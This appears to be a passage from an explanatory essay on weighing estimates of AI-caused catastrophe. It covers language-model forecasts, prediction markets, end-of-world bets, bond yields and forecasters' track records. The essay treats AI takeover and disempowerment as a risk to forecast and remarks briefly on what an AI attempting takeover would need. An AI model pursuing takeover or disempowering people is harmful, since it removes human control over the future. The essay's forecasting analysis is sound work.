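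If one of the middle two models had dropped out and its replacement had also given 1.5%, the median would have fallen from 6% to between 3% and 4.5%. Such replacements will happen, because new models keep overtaking old ones on the index. A reader who follows the dashboard should record the models' names with each reading and, when the line-up changes, compare only the models that appear in both readings.

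Unlike human panelists, AIRO's models can answer many questions without fatigue, so the institute can collect forecasts for many dates and levels of harm and repeat them under different assumptions. In one exercise, each model first forecast how capable the best AI system would be in six months. It then assumed that capability would reach the 75th percentile of its own forecast. Under that assumption, the forecast probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2030 were 1.42 times as high.

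### 241 models and one answer

Kauk's study used far more models and found that they agreed closely. In November 2026 he asked 241 models from 33 developers the general question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, word for word. The question has no deadline and covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. The models' median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers.

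This 10.0% and AIRO's 12.3% measure different outcomes, so their closeness doesn't confirm either one. A disaster that killed a fifth of humanity would count toward AIRO's figure, but it would count toward Kauk's only if people also permanently lost control of their future. Kauk's figure also includes a permanent takeover that killed no one, which AIRO's leaves out. Kauk's is therefore the figure to compare with the 30% for takeover in the December note, and AIRO's is the one to compare with the note's 15% for catastrophe.

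Even if the questions had matched, agreement between models would be weak evidence. It would be like agreement among 241 pupils who all looked up a mountain's height in the same encyclopedia. If the book has a misprint, they will all repeat it, and asking another thousand pupils who used it won't help.

Language models learn from human writing, including articles about surveys of AI researchers and lists of famous people's p(doom). In Kauk's study, 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like, although the models had no web access. He concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by how companies train models to respond. AIRO's models can also look up the latest human forecasts online. So a reader who counts the researchers' survey as one source and the models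 as a second is partly counting the survey twice.

The models' estimate of 10% was twice the researchers' median on this question, so the models aren't just copying one survey. The 10% could blend the survey's medians and means with the higher numbers that well-known people give in interviews. Kauk also found that the typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. That rise is harder to explain as copying. More capable models might assess the danger better, or they might just have memorized more of what worried people have written. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates persist when developers leave published figures out of the training data.

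More reasoning made almost no difference to the estimates, though it raised the upper end of the range the models gave. If the models were working the problem out for themselves, one might expect longer reasoning to change their answers at least a little. Newer models didn't give higher estimates than older ones, but their estimates were closer together.

Many people will consult a single chatbot instead of a study, but the same model can give different answers to the same question. In Kauk's data, the reliability of a single answer was 0.54, where 1 would mean no variation between runs, and averaging five answers raised it to 0.85. Someone who dislikes the first answer and asks again therefore has a fair chance of getting a number she prefers. If she uses a chatbot at all, she should decide on the wording and on five runs in advance, then keep the average whatever it is.

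### Whether AI systems match superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's case for taking AIRO seriously depends partly on how well AI systems can forecast. The institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions whose answers will soon be known. In April 2026 superforecasters still led, according to the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The best one, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

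The institute cautioned that it last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024 and has since relied on a statistical adjustment for how hard different questions are. The original superforecasters and the latest models have answered none of the same questions.

Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, replied the same month with *Not So Fast* (2026), which objects that the benchmark's human baseline dates from 2024, when the forecasters worked mostly alone and rarely revised their forecasts. Superforecasters normally work in teams, which do better than individuals. The company also considers many of the questions too easy to answer from sports or climate databases. It suspects that AI systems do well on market questions by copying the market price, since the institute itself had found that one older model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

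Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this argument. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) closes with a notice that the company provides superforecasters' analysis to governments and businesses, which would have less reason to pay for it if a cheap AI system did as well. Its claims are therefore worth checking, and the main ones hold up. The institute concedes the point about 2024. On copying, Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, compared the benchmark's forecasters with the market prices they had received. None clearly beat those prices, but neither did the superforecasters' median, so the result can't show that humans have an edge.

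*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting site Metaculus, reports that a team of the site's professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots in all four quarterly contests the site held. The last contest covered the second quarter of 2025, more than a year before the parity claim, though professionals still led individual bots on the site's leaderboard in May 2026. The synthesis also casts doubt on earlier claims of parity, including the one in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), because they relied heavily on questions whose answers were already known. A system with web access can accidentally find the outcome it is supposed to predict.

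A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* thought it unfair to the model to compare it with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, since the median usually beats most of the group's members. The best AI systems and the best humans look too close to rank on short-range questions. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post by the blogger Scott Alexander, reaches the same conclusion, though it suggests that AI may be slightly better in finance and humans slightly better elsewhere.

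The dispute matters less for p(doom) than its intensity suggests. The Cassi system combines several models in an elaborate pipeline, so its score doesn't necessarily apply to the four models behind AIRO. More importantly, every benchmark question scored so far was about the near future. Forecasters with equal short-range skill should roughly agree on the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 if that skill is enough to determine it, but AIRO's 12.3% is nearly six times the 2.13% that superforecasters gave in 2022. Four years of AI progress may explain some of the difference, but nobody can say how much without the superforecasters' current median.

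Alexander asked two AI forecasting systems for the chance of a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, with technical checks on data centres. They gave estimates of 1% and 2.2%. He was dismayed, because the movement he belongs to had been putting a lot of money and energy into getting such a treaty. He decided that the question was outside the range where such systems are reliable, then admitted that he had rejected their forecasts the first time they seriously conflicted with his view of the world. His reason was good, since the evidence that AI forecasters are reliable is thinnest for long-range and unprecedented events. But the same reason would have applied to a forecast of 40%, and he might not have thought of it then.

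## Reading prediction markets and other bets on catastrophe

Traders in a prediction market can lose money by being wrong, which gives them a reason to set aside what they hope or fear. Alexander lost nothing by rejecting a forecast he disliked, and people who answer surveys about extinction don't risk money either. The risk of loss makes a market a useful check on a private estimate about an election or a company's share price, but not about human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings.

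### How a price becomes a probability

In early November 2026, Polymarket, a site where traders bet real money on future events, had a market on what Anthropic would be worth after it went public. In that market, *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, a "Yes" share for the range from $1.50 trillion to $1.75 trillion cost 68.3 cents and a "No" share cost 37.3 cents. Each share pays $1 if its answer is right and nothing otherwise.

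A trader who thought the chance was 80% would expect a Yes share to pay 80 cents on average, so she would buy at 68.3 cents. A trader who thought it was 50% would buy No. Buying raises a share's price until few traders see a bargain on either side. Here, only someone whose estimate was between 62.7% and 68.3% had no reason to trade. Polymarket displayed 66%, about the middle of that range.

Suppose a trader gives AI a 30% chance of wiping out humanity by 2100, and a Yes share, which pays a dollar if that happens, costs 10 cents. The share would be a bargain if she could spend the dollar, but she can't, so the payout is worth nothing to her even if she is right. She could buy the share hoping to sell it later to someone more frightened, but then she is betting on how frightened other people will become.

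A No buyer can collect, but only after 74 years. If she could earn 2% a year above inflation elsewhere, a dollar in 2100 is worth about 23 cents today. Even if she were certain that humanity would survive, she should therefore pay no more than 23 cents for a No share, unless the platform pays interest on her stake. The Yes buyer and the No buyer must together put up the $1 that the winner will receive, but they would offer at most 23 cents between them, so this market wouldn't exist if people traded only for profit.

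People trade in such markets anyway, so they must have other reasons, such as fun, attention or the wish to register an opinion. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, concludes that these markets "trade more like opinion polls". *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* argues that the incentives favour No, since only a bet on No can make a profit, which would make prices too low. That is plausible for a market that closes in three years. For one that closes in 2100, the long wait also discourages No buyers, so we can't tell whether the price is too high or too low.

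### What Manifold and Metaculus show

The best-known extinction figures come from Manifold and Metaculus, where nobody bets real money. Manifold traders bet a play currency called mana, while Metaculus forecasters stake nothing and earn points for accuracy.

The Manifold figure below is from Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, which shows play money with a dollar sign, so the market appears to have attracted $4.2 million. The Metaculus questions are *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017); *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024); *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018); and a question about causes from Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018).

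| Question | Site | Figure | People | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI wipe out humanity before 2100? | Manifold | 14% | 814 | June 2026 |
| Will humans go extinct before 2100? | Metaculus | 1% | About 1,700 | November 2025 |
| Will AI cause the population to fall below 5,000 before 2100? | Metaculus | 2% | 76 | October 2025 |
| Will the population fall by at least 10% in any five years by 2100? | Metaculus | 35% | 413 | November 2025 |
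| If a global catastrophe occurs, will an AI failure be the cause? | Metaculus | 27% | 433 | October 2025 |

The teacher could cite the 1% forecast of human extinction by 2100, and her brother could cite the 14% one. His should be lower, because it counts only extinction caused by AI, while hers counts extinction from any cause.

The 14% could easily be too high without anyone correcting it. A trader who is sure that humanity will survive can pay 86 mana for a No share and receive 100 mana in 2100, a return of about 0.2% a year. She'd do better in almost any other market on the site.

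Metaculus doesn't require forecasters to tie up money, but it still can't reward anyone for predicting extinction correctly. A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* quotes half-joking advice to enter the lowest possible probability, because it will earn the most points if humanity survives, and nobody will check the scores if it doesn't. The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring to avoid this problem. Nobody knows how many Metaculus forecasters follow the advice, but the incentive can only bias the 1% downward.

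The Metaculus figures are also hard to reconcile. A fall below 5,000 people is a slightly broader outcome than extinction, but that would explain the difference between 2% and 1% only if a few thousand people survived in about half the cases where AI caused such a fall. Rounding may explain part of the difference. Most likely, the 76 people who answered the question about AI were more worried than the 1,700 who answered the general one.

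Multiplying the last two rows gives a rough figure of 9% for an AI catastrophe by 2100. Hadshar lists an older Metaculus figure of 3.99%. The 9% combines medians from two different groups of people, and questions in this series can be very unstable, so it may not match the 15% in the December note as well as it appears to. One question is whether an AI catastrophe, if it occurs, would reduce the population by 95% or more. Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series* showed a median of 68% from 226 forecasters in about October 2024. In December, Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) showed 45% from 241 forecasters, with a range of 13% to 86%. By August 2025 the figure was 22%.

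It is hard to think of any news in those ten months that made an AI catastrophe a third as likely to kill nearly everyone. Opinions are so far apart that few answers lie near the middle, so a small number of people can move the median a long way. Multiplying the 9% by this figure gives 6% with the first reading and 2% with the last.

### The doubter pays first

Two people can bet on the end of the world if the one who doubts it pays in advance, so that the other can spend the money before the world ends. The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky made such a bet in 2017, on terms given in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Caplan paid $100 at the start, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

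The bet covers a narrow event. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". A disaster with a thousand survivors would therefore count as extinction in the tournament but not in the bet. Caplan also wins if someone deliberately uses an AI they control to end the world.

The terms imply a break-even probability. Call the chance that the world ends before repayment p, the repayment multiple R and the number of years T. Let r be the yearly return above inflation that the lender wants for waiting. A promise of R dollars in T years is worth R/(1 + r)^T today if repayment is certain. If it comes only when the world survives, it is worth (1 − p) times as much. The lender breaks even when that equals the $1 he paid:

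(1 − p) × R / (1 + r)^T = 1, so p = 1 − (1 + r)^T / R

In this bet R is 2 and T is about 13. Caplan breaks even at p = 17% if he wants a return of 4% a year, at 35% if he wants 2%, and at zero if he wants 5.5%. A lender should accept the bet if his own estimate is below the break-even point, and a borrower should accept if his is above it, each using his own r. The formula therefore gives a limit on each man's estimate rather than a forecast they share, and lowering r from 4% to 2% doubles that limit.

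Caplan saw the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would stay below 5.5%. The formula instead assumes that he would otherwise have spent the $100 straight away. If he would have bought a government bond, the end of the world would have made that worthless too. The factor (1 − p) then applies to both choices and cancels out, so he only has to compare what they pay if the world survives. The same is true of a borrower who could have gone to a bank. Someone whose savings earn 2% and someone whose credit card charges 15% could both gain from this bet without disagreeing about AI.

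The probability implied by a shorter bet depends less on the interest rate. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a bet in which Caplan paid Greg Colbourn, who expects an AI disaster soon, $250 in return for an inflation-adjusted $500 if the world survives to the same date in 2030. If we round the period up to four years, the break-even probability of disaster is 42% at an interest rate of 4% and 46% at 2%. Colbourn is in effect borrowing at about 19% a year above inflation, which suggests that he really does expect a disaster.

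But he may also value the publicity. In the discussion under *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, about another such bet, he agreed that part of the value lay in defending a radical idea in public, and wrote that a smaller stake would have had less impact. The terms of a bet don't show how much the publicity is worth to a bettor. If it were worth $100 to someone borrowing Caplan's $250, their break-even probability at 4% interest would fall from 42% to 18%.

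### Would doom raise interest rates?

Caplan remarks that he has never met a pessimist about AI who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years. If many people borrowed this way, interest rates would rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) built a forecasting method on this idea in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. People have little reason to save if they expect to die soon or expect AI to make them rich. In both cases, lenders become scarce and long-term real interest rates rise.

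The simplest version of their argument uses a textbook formula, the Ramsey rule:

real interest rate ≈ ρ + δ + γg

ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of dying, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra spending loses value to them. If γ is 2, a common assumption, one extra percentage point of growth adds two points to the interest rate, and one extra point of yearly extinction risk adds one.

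Chow and his co-authors support the part of the argument about growth with data on inflation-linked bonds from four countries and surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. In the blog post that preceded the paper, they pointed out that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or investors were badly underestimating it.

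Even if the argument is right, it can't do much to check a p(doom) of ordinary size. The tournament's experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, which is about 0.04% a year if the risk is spread evenly. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about 0.005% a year. The rule predicts that interest rates would change by less than 0.04 percentage points if every investor switched from one view to the other, which is too small to distinguish from the effects of inflation, government borrowing and other factors. Low rates are evidence only that most investors don't expect doom, or enormous growth, within a few decades.

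The best test so far looked at how bond yields, the interest rates that bonds pay, changed around the release of new AI models. The July 2026 revision of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks after the release. They should have risen if investors saw each new model as bringing explosive growth or extinction closer. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

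Under a simple model, the average release would mean that investors had lowered their estimate of yearly consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an "extreme outcome" by 0.098 points. The second reading is not clearly reassuring, because extreme outcomes include both extinction and a world so abundant that money no longer matters. The size of the drop is also implausible. Thirty cuts of 0.098 points add up to almost 3 points, so investors would have had to start with an estimate of at least 3% a year, or raise their estimate again between releases.

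Andrews and Farboodi also ran a check based on the payout problem. Ordinary government bonds and inflation-linked ones would be equally worthless after extinction, so if only the chance of extinction changed, the ratio of their prices should stay the same. The ratio did change for long-term bonds, so something else was also moving prices.

Economists have suggested several reasons why interest rates could fall without markets expecting less growth. In a model by Caleb Maresca, which Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises, the safe interest rate falls to almost zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%. In Andrews and Farboodi's account of the idea, the rate could fall because the gains go to owners of risky assets, while the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to have less. The research behind *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on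 AI*, as Andrews and Farboodi describe it, suggests another reason, which is that good news about AI improves the government's finances and makes its debt safer. The kind of release may also matter. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell after companies released closed models but rose after the release of models that anyone can download.

A person could read a fall in bond yields as a sign of safety, disappointing growth or booming growth. Bond yields can't be used as an outside check on p(doom) until economists at least agree on which way yields should move.

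### Markets that can pay out

Prediction markets are more useful for events people will be alive to see. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* counts 2,821 markets on risks such as wars and bank failures on Polymarket and its rival Kalshi, with $3.8 billion in total trading. During the 2026 Iran war, energy traders and shipping companies had a practical use for such forecasts. But half of the markets had attracted less than $82,000 each, so the total is a poor guide to any one of them.

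Markets about AI often settle on something other than what their titles suggest. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* gives 44% for "before 2030", but it pays out if OpenAI announces that it has reached artificial general intelligence. The company might make that announcement for commercial reasons, or reach the goal and call it something else. In June 2026, Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027* tracked a similar market with 504 traders and only $9,139 available to trade against. One person with a few thousand dollars could probably have shifted its price.

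Some markets can help with the anchors themselves. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* is a bet on whether the median answer to the long-run question in the next survey of AI researchers will be above 5%. In May 2026 the price was 69%, with 49 traders. That seems high, since only 38% of respondents gave 10% or more in 2023 and few people choose a number between 5% and 10%. But the survey result will resolve the market, and anyone who thinks the price is wrong can bet against it and profit if they are right.

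Attempts to design markets that pay out on the distant question have mostly produced novelties with few traders. In Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe*, the creator promises to ask experts in 2100 what probability of doom people should have given in 2023. The market had 17 traders and a price of 38%, and a commenter asked what would happen if the creator died before then. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, in which two people had traded, gives a 66% chance that AI will reduce humanity below 5,000 people if there is an earlier AI catastrophe and the response is insufficient.

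A better approach is to bet on what the two sides expect to see first. In Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky, who thinks AI will change the world economy dramatically for better or worse, wins $5,000 if certain large economic changes happen by the end of 2044. *AI Doom Markets* lists markets on whether there will be a military operation to slow down AI development by 2030 or 2035, though it warns that many of its markets have little trading. Neither kind of event is a catastrophe, so their prices aren't comparable to the 15% in the December note. They can show whether the world is moving in the direction assumed in that estimate.

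### When to write a market figure down

- Ask whether someone who bet on the bad outcome and was right could collect and spend the money. If not, treat the figure as an opinion poll, whatever currency the traders used. Manifold's 14% fails here.
- Copy out the rule for settling the bet and ignore the title. "OpenAI announces AGI by the end of 2029" is a different event from "AGI by the end of 2029".
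- Prefer markets that close within two or three years. For anything longer, work out what a correct No bet earns per year, and distrust the price if a savings account pays more.
- Look at how many people took part, how much money is available to trade against, and how the figure has moved over the past year. A large crowd is not enough, since the Metaculus question that fell from 68% to 22% had well over 200 forecasters.
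- Check the figure against related questions on the same site. If a part comes out more likely than the whole, don't rely on either number for small differences.
- For a private bet, work out the break-even probability at 2% and at 4% interest. If the two differ by more than a few points, the bet is mostly about interest rates.
- Record the date and the prices of both Yes and No. A change in your own estimate that is smaller than the gap between them doesn't put you at odds with the market.

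## Judging the forecasters by their record

A reader might hope to choose between the superforecasters' 2.13% and the AI experts' 12% by checking which group has been right more often. Most of the 2022 tournament's questions are still open, but in September 2025 the organisers scored the 38 out of 172 that had answers. These covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

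Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. That gap could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. The public's median forecast for extinction from AI fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts, but it shouldn't serve as a tie-breaker given the public's poor record.

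Individual superforecasters and experts also failed to beat two simple rules: predict no change, or predict that the current trend will continue. The rules did well because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. This reflects poorly on the forecasters, but it doesn't support a low p(doom), because predicting no change would have scored just as well between 2022 and 2025 in a world where AI kills a tenth of humanity in 2040.

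Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, over five times the gap between the best and worst groups. Even the medians didn't beat trend extrapolation, though there was weak evidence that they beat the no-change rule. The teacher began with one man's estimate of 10%. Given this record, she has good reason to compare her own estimate with a group's median instead, but hardly any reason to prefer one group to the other.

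### AI progress surprised both groups

The near-tie is an average over very different subjects. On AI, the experts did better.

| Result that occurred | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
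| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Each ratio measures how strongly one result favours the experts' picture of AI progress over the superforecasters'. The four results weren't independent, because they all happened when language models improved quickly, and anyone who failed to foresee that would have missed all four. If they count as a single surprise, the ratio is about 2.5 to 1, and a reader who had been undecided between the two pictures would then be 71% confident in the experts' one. Multiplying the four ratios, as a reader could if the results were independent, gives about 65 to 1, or 98% confidence. The 71% figure is closer to what the evidence supports.

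The experts were only less wrong, since they gave an average of about one chance in four to what happened.

On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake and overestimated progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 600,000, but the actual amount was 10,000.

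In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about the climate. People who work on a technology may tend to expect a lot from it, and in AI that expectation may have happened to be right. There are too few questions to tell this apart from real insight into AI, but the possibility is a reason not to read too much into the 2.5.

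### Accuracy and worry

For someone checking a p(doom), the most important result is that participants who were more accurate on short-range questions were not consistently more or less worried about long-term risks, so a reader can't adjust an estimate by following them. The institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared what each group thought about risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and forecasts of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

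The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower risk estimates than the rest, which seemed to suggest that people with better judgement worry less. Scores based on real events haven't shown the same pattern, which weakens that earlier hint.

A correlation near zero doesn't prove that skill and worry are unrelated. With about 170 people, a correlation has to be larger than roughly 0.15 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Luck also affects scores on 38 questions, which makes real relationships harder to detect. If people's risk estimates are stable, the observed correlation is about the true one multiplied by the square root of the scores' reliability (the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting skill). If that share is a quarter and the true correlation is 0.3, the researchers would expect to see 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15, which they could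 easily mistake for no correlation. A moderate link in either direction could therefore still exist, though nobody has found one so far.

The newer expert panel, LEAP, also provides evidence on this question, but only for the public. Murphy and colleagues had accuracy scores from earlier studies for some of the panel's public participants and compared these with their forecasts about AI. The correlations ranged from −0.2 to 0.27, so past accuracy explained at most about 7% of the variation in forecasts on any question. More accurate people tended to expect more investment in AI and more use of AI companions, but slower progress in drug discovery, self-driving taxis and mathematics.

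In mathematics, the people with the worse records turned out to be closer to what happened, at least if one goes by the headlines.

### A Millennium problem and the small print

In August and September 2025, LEAP's panellists estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven of these problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for each. At the time of the survey, mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040.

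The following September, AI solved one of them. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how some 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI proved that the Navier-Stokes equations for flowing fluids can break down. The agents found the proof in 88 hours, and another model took 17 more to put it into a form that a computer could check. OpenAI announced the proof on 8 September.

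The experts' 10% and 20% were not necessarily badly wrong, because the rules for scoring the question are narrower than its title. Under the rules Murphy and colleagues set out, a "yes" requires credible reports from the Clay institute that AI has found a solution, or that humans have found one and testify to substantial help from AI. In the second case, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI-assisted part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". Without credible reports from the institute by the deadline, the answer is "no".

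The Clay institute is slow to award its prizes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel's research, says the institute's rules set three conditions. A qualifying outlet must have published the solution, at least two years must have passed since publication, and mathematicians must generally accept the solution. For the Poincaré conjecture, the prize came more than seven years after publication. Mayland therefore reasoned that a "yes" by the end of 2027 would require publication before the end of 2025, and gave it a 2% chance.

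The Navier-Stokes proof came too late for that, so the 2027 question will probably resolve to "no" even though AI has solved a Millennium problem. It could still resolve to "yes", because the panel's rules mention reports of a solution, not the award of a prize, and the Clay institute could report a solution earlier. If the answer is "no", everyone who gave a low probability will get an excellent score. LEAP uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"), so lower is better. Mayland's 2% would score 0.0004 and the median expert's 10% would score 0.01. These scores wouldn't distinguish people who read the rules closely from people who thought AI was hopeless at mathematics.

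The 2030 question could resolve either way. If a journal publishes the proof by the end of 2028, the Clay Institute could still report a solution in time, but it would have to act quickly.

The forecasts for 2040 are a fairer test of what people thought AI could do, because even a seven-year delay fits easily into the 15 years between the survey and the deadline. The median expert still gave AI a 40% chance of failing, and a quarter of the experts gave it less than a 30% chance of success. LEAP's report on the survey shows that many of the doubters thought the current kind of AI couldn't produce the conceptual breakthroughs required, and weren't thinking about prize rules. One specialist wrote that existing systems didn't seem able to do such creative mathematics "at all", and others called for entirely new architectures, but AI succeeded about a year later.

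Many of the more optimistic panellists relied on a January 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year or a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland gave this remark more weight than anything else and put the chance at 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. A rival company solved one two months after that year and a half ended. Ignoring Hassabis's remark made forecasts worse, though it is usually sensible to ignore a chief executive's predictions about his own products.

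None of this helps a reader choose between experts and superforecasters. Their medians for 2030 were 20.4% and 20.5%, so they will get practically the same score whatever the Clay institute decides.

### Three and a half hours

The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizons can be misread in a different way. A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI model can do by how long they take a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR fits a curve to a model's results on over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and uses it to estimate the task length at which the model should succeed 50% or 80% of the time. Models are more reliable on shorter tasks, so the 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon.

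In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. The highest value when the survey opened was 1.5 hours.

Someone checking these forecasts will probably come across much larger numbers. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which METR had measured two months before the survey opened. This is a 50% horizon, so it is almost no help in judging the panel's forecast of 3.4 hours, even though that forecast is less than a third as long.

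Later measurements of the 80% horizon are the right comparison for the experts' forecast. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted when it published the forecasts. That was still the latest entry on METR's page at the start of September. On this measure, the experts' forecast for the whole year had nearly come true by early May.

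The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours has probably come true since. It was only about 10% above the May figure, and in June METR (2026) tested a later model, Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that the model generally did better than an early version of the Mythos preview.

The forecasts also imply that horizons would double about every seven months, going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months. That was roughly the average pace between 2019 and 2025. More recently, horizons had been doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, 1.5 hours in April would become 6.4 hours by the end of December, and 3.1 hours in May would become 12 hours. METR finds similar trends for the 50% and 80% horizons, so the panel seems to have used the older, slower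 trend. The tournament's forecasters had also failed to beat trend extrapolation.

These projections could be wrong, and the measurements are rough. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that systematic errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while doubling times changed by less than 10%. We can therefore infer very little about what AI can do from the difference between 3.1 and 3.4 hours. The measured pace of growth is more reliable, and both groups seem to have underestimated it by about the same amount.

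### From faster progress to greater risk

The teacher's brother could defend his 23% by arguing that because superforecasters underestimated AI progress, they must also be underestimating the risk.

His argument is incomplete. If we ignore disasters caused by weaker systems, the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is the chance that powerful AI arrives in time, multiplied by the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. The superforecasters' record on benchmarks is evidence about the first chance. His conclusion also requires that their low estimates of risk came from low expectations about progress, and that nothing else would offset the effect of correcting those expectations.

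The superforecasters' own answers show how large the correction would be. In the survey after the tournament, they gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. Their estimate of extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, rising to 1% on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. Together, these figures imply about 0.11% if it doesn't, though this is only approximate because they are medians for separate questions. If recent progress should have raised the 13% to 60%, their estimate of extinction would be 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 0.11%, or about 0.64%. That is nearly three times their original estimate, but less than a third of the experts' 2%. Even if they had been certain that AGI would arrive by 2070, their estimate would have been only 1%.

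So the brother is right about the direction, but that doesn't justify the experts' estimate, let alone his own. He could reply that people who misjudged how well AI would do on a test have probably also misjudged how much harm it could do. That argument has some merit, and it would raise the second factor. Fast progress also leaves less time to make AI safe.

This argument has several problems, though. The experts also underestimated AI progress, so by the same reasoning their 12% would need raising, and it isn't obvious where the raising should stop. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, which doesn't suggest a general habit of underestimating change. And the progress that surprised people was mostly on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Newsroom America reports that when METR had models design new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of them useful, and that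 models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI that tried to take over would presumably need this kind of judgement, which is harder to check, although AI could improve quickly at that too.

People who expect a great deal from AI also underestimate it. Cotra, for example, thought in 2022 that AI would most likely transform the world by about 2040, while her model gave a date around 2090 when researchers used the tournament superforecasters' assumptions. In January 2026, her median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out weeks later with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, and by March Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative. If underestimating AI showed that a person was too relaxed about the risk, then nearly everyone who has written down forecasts would be too relaxed.

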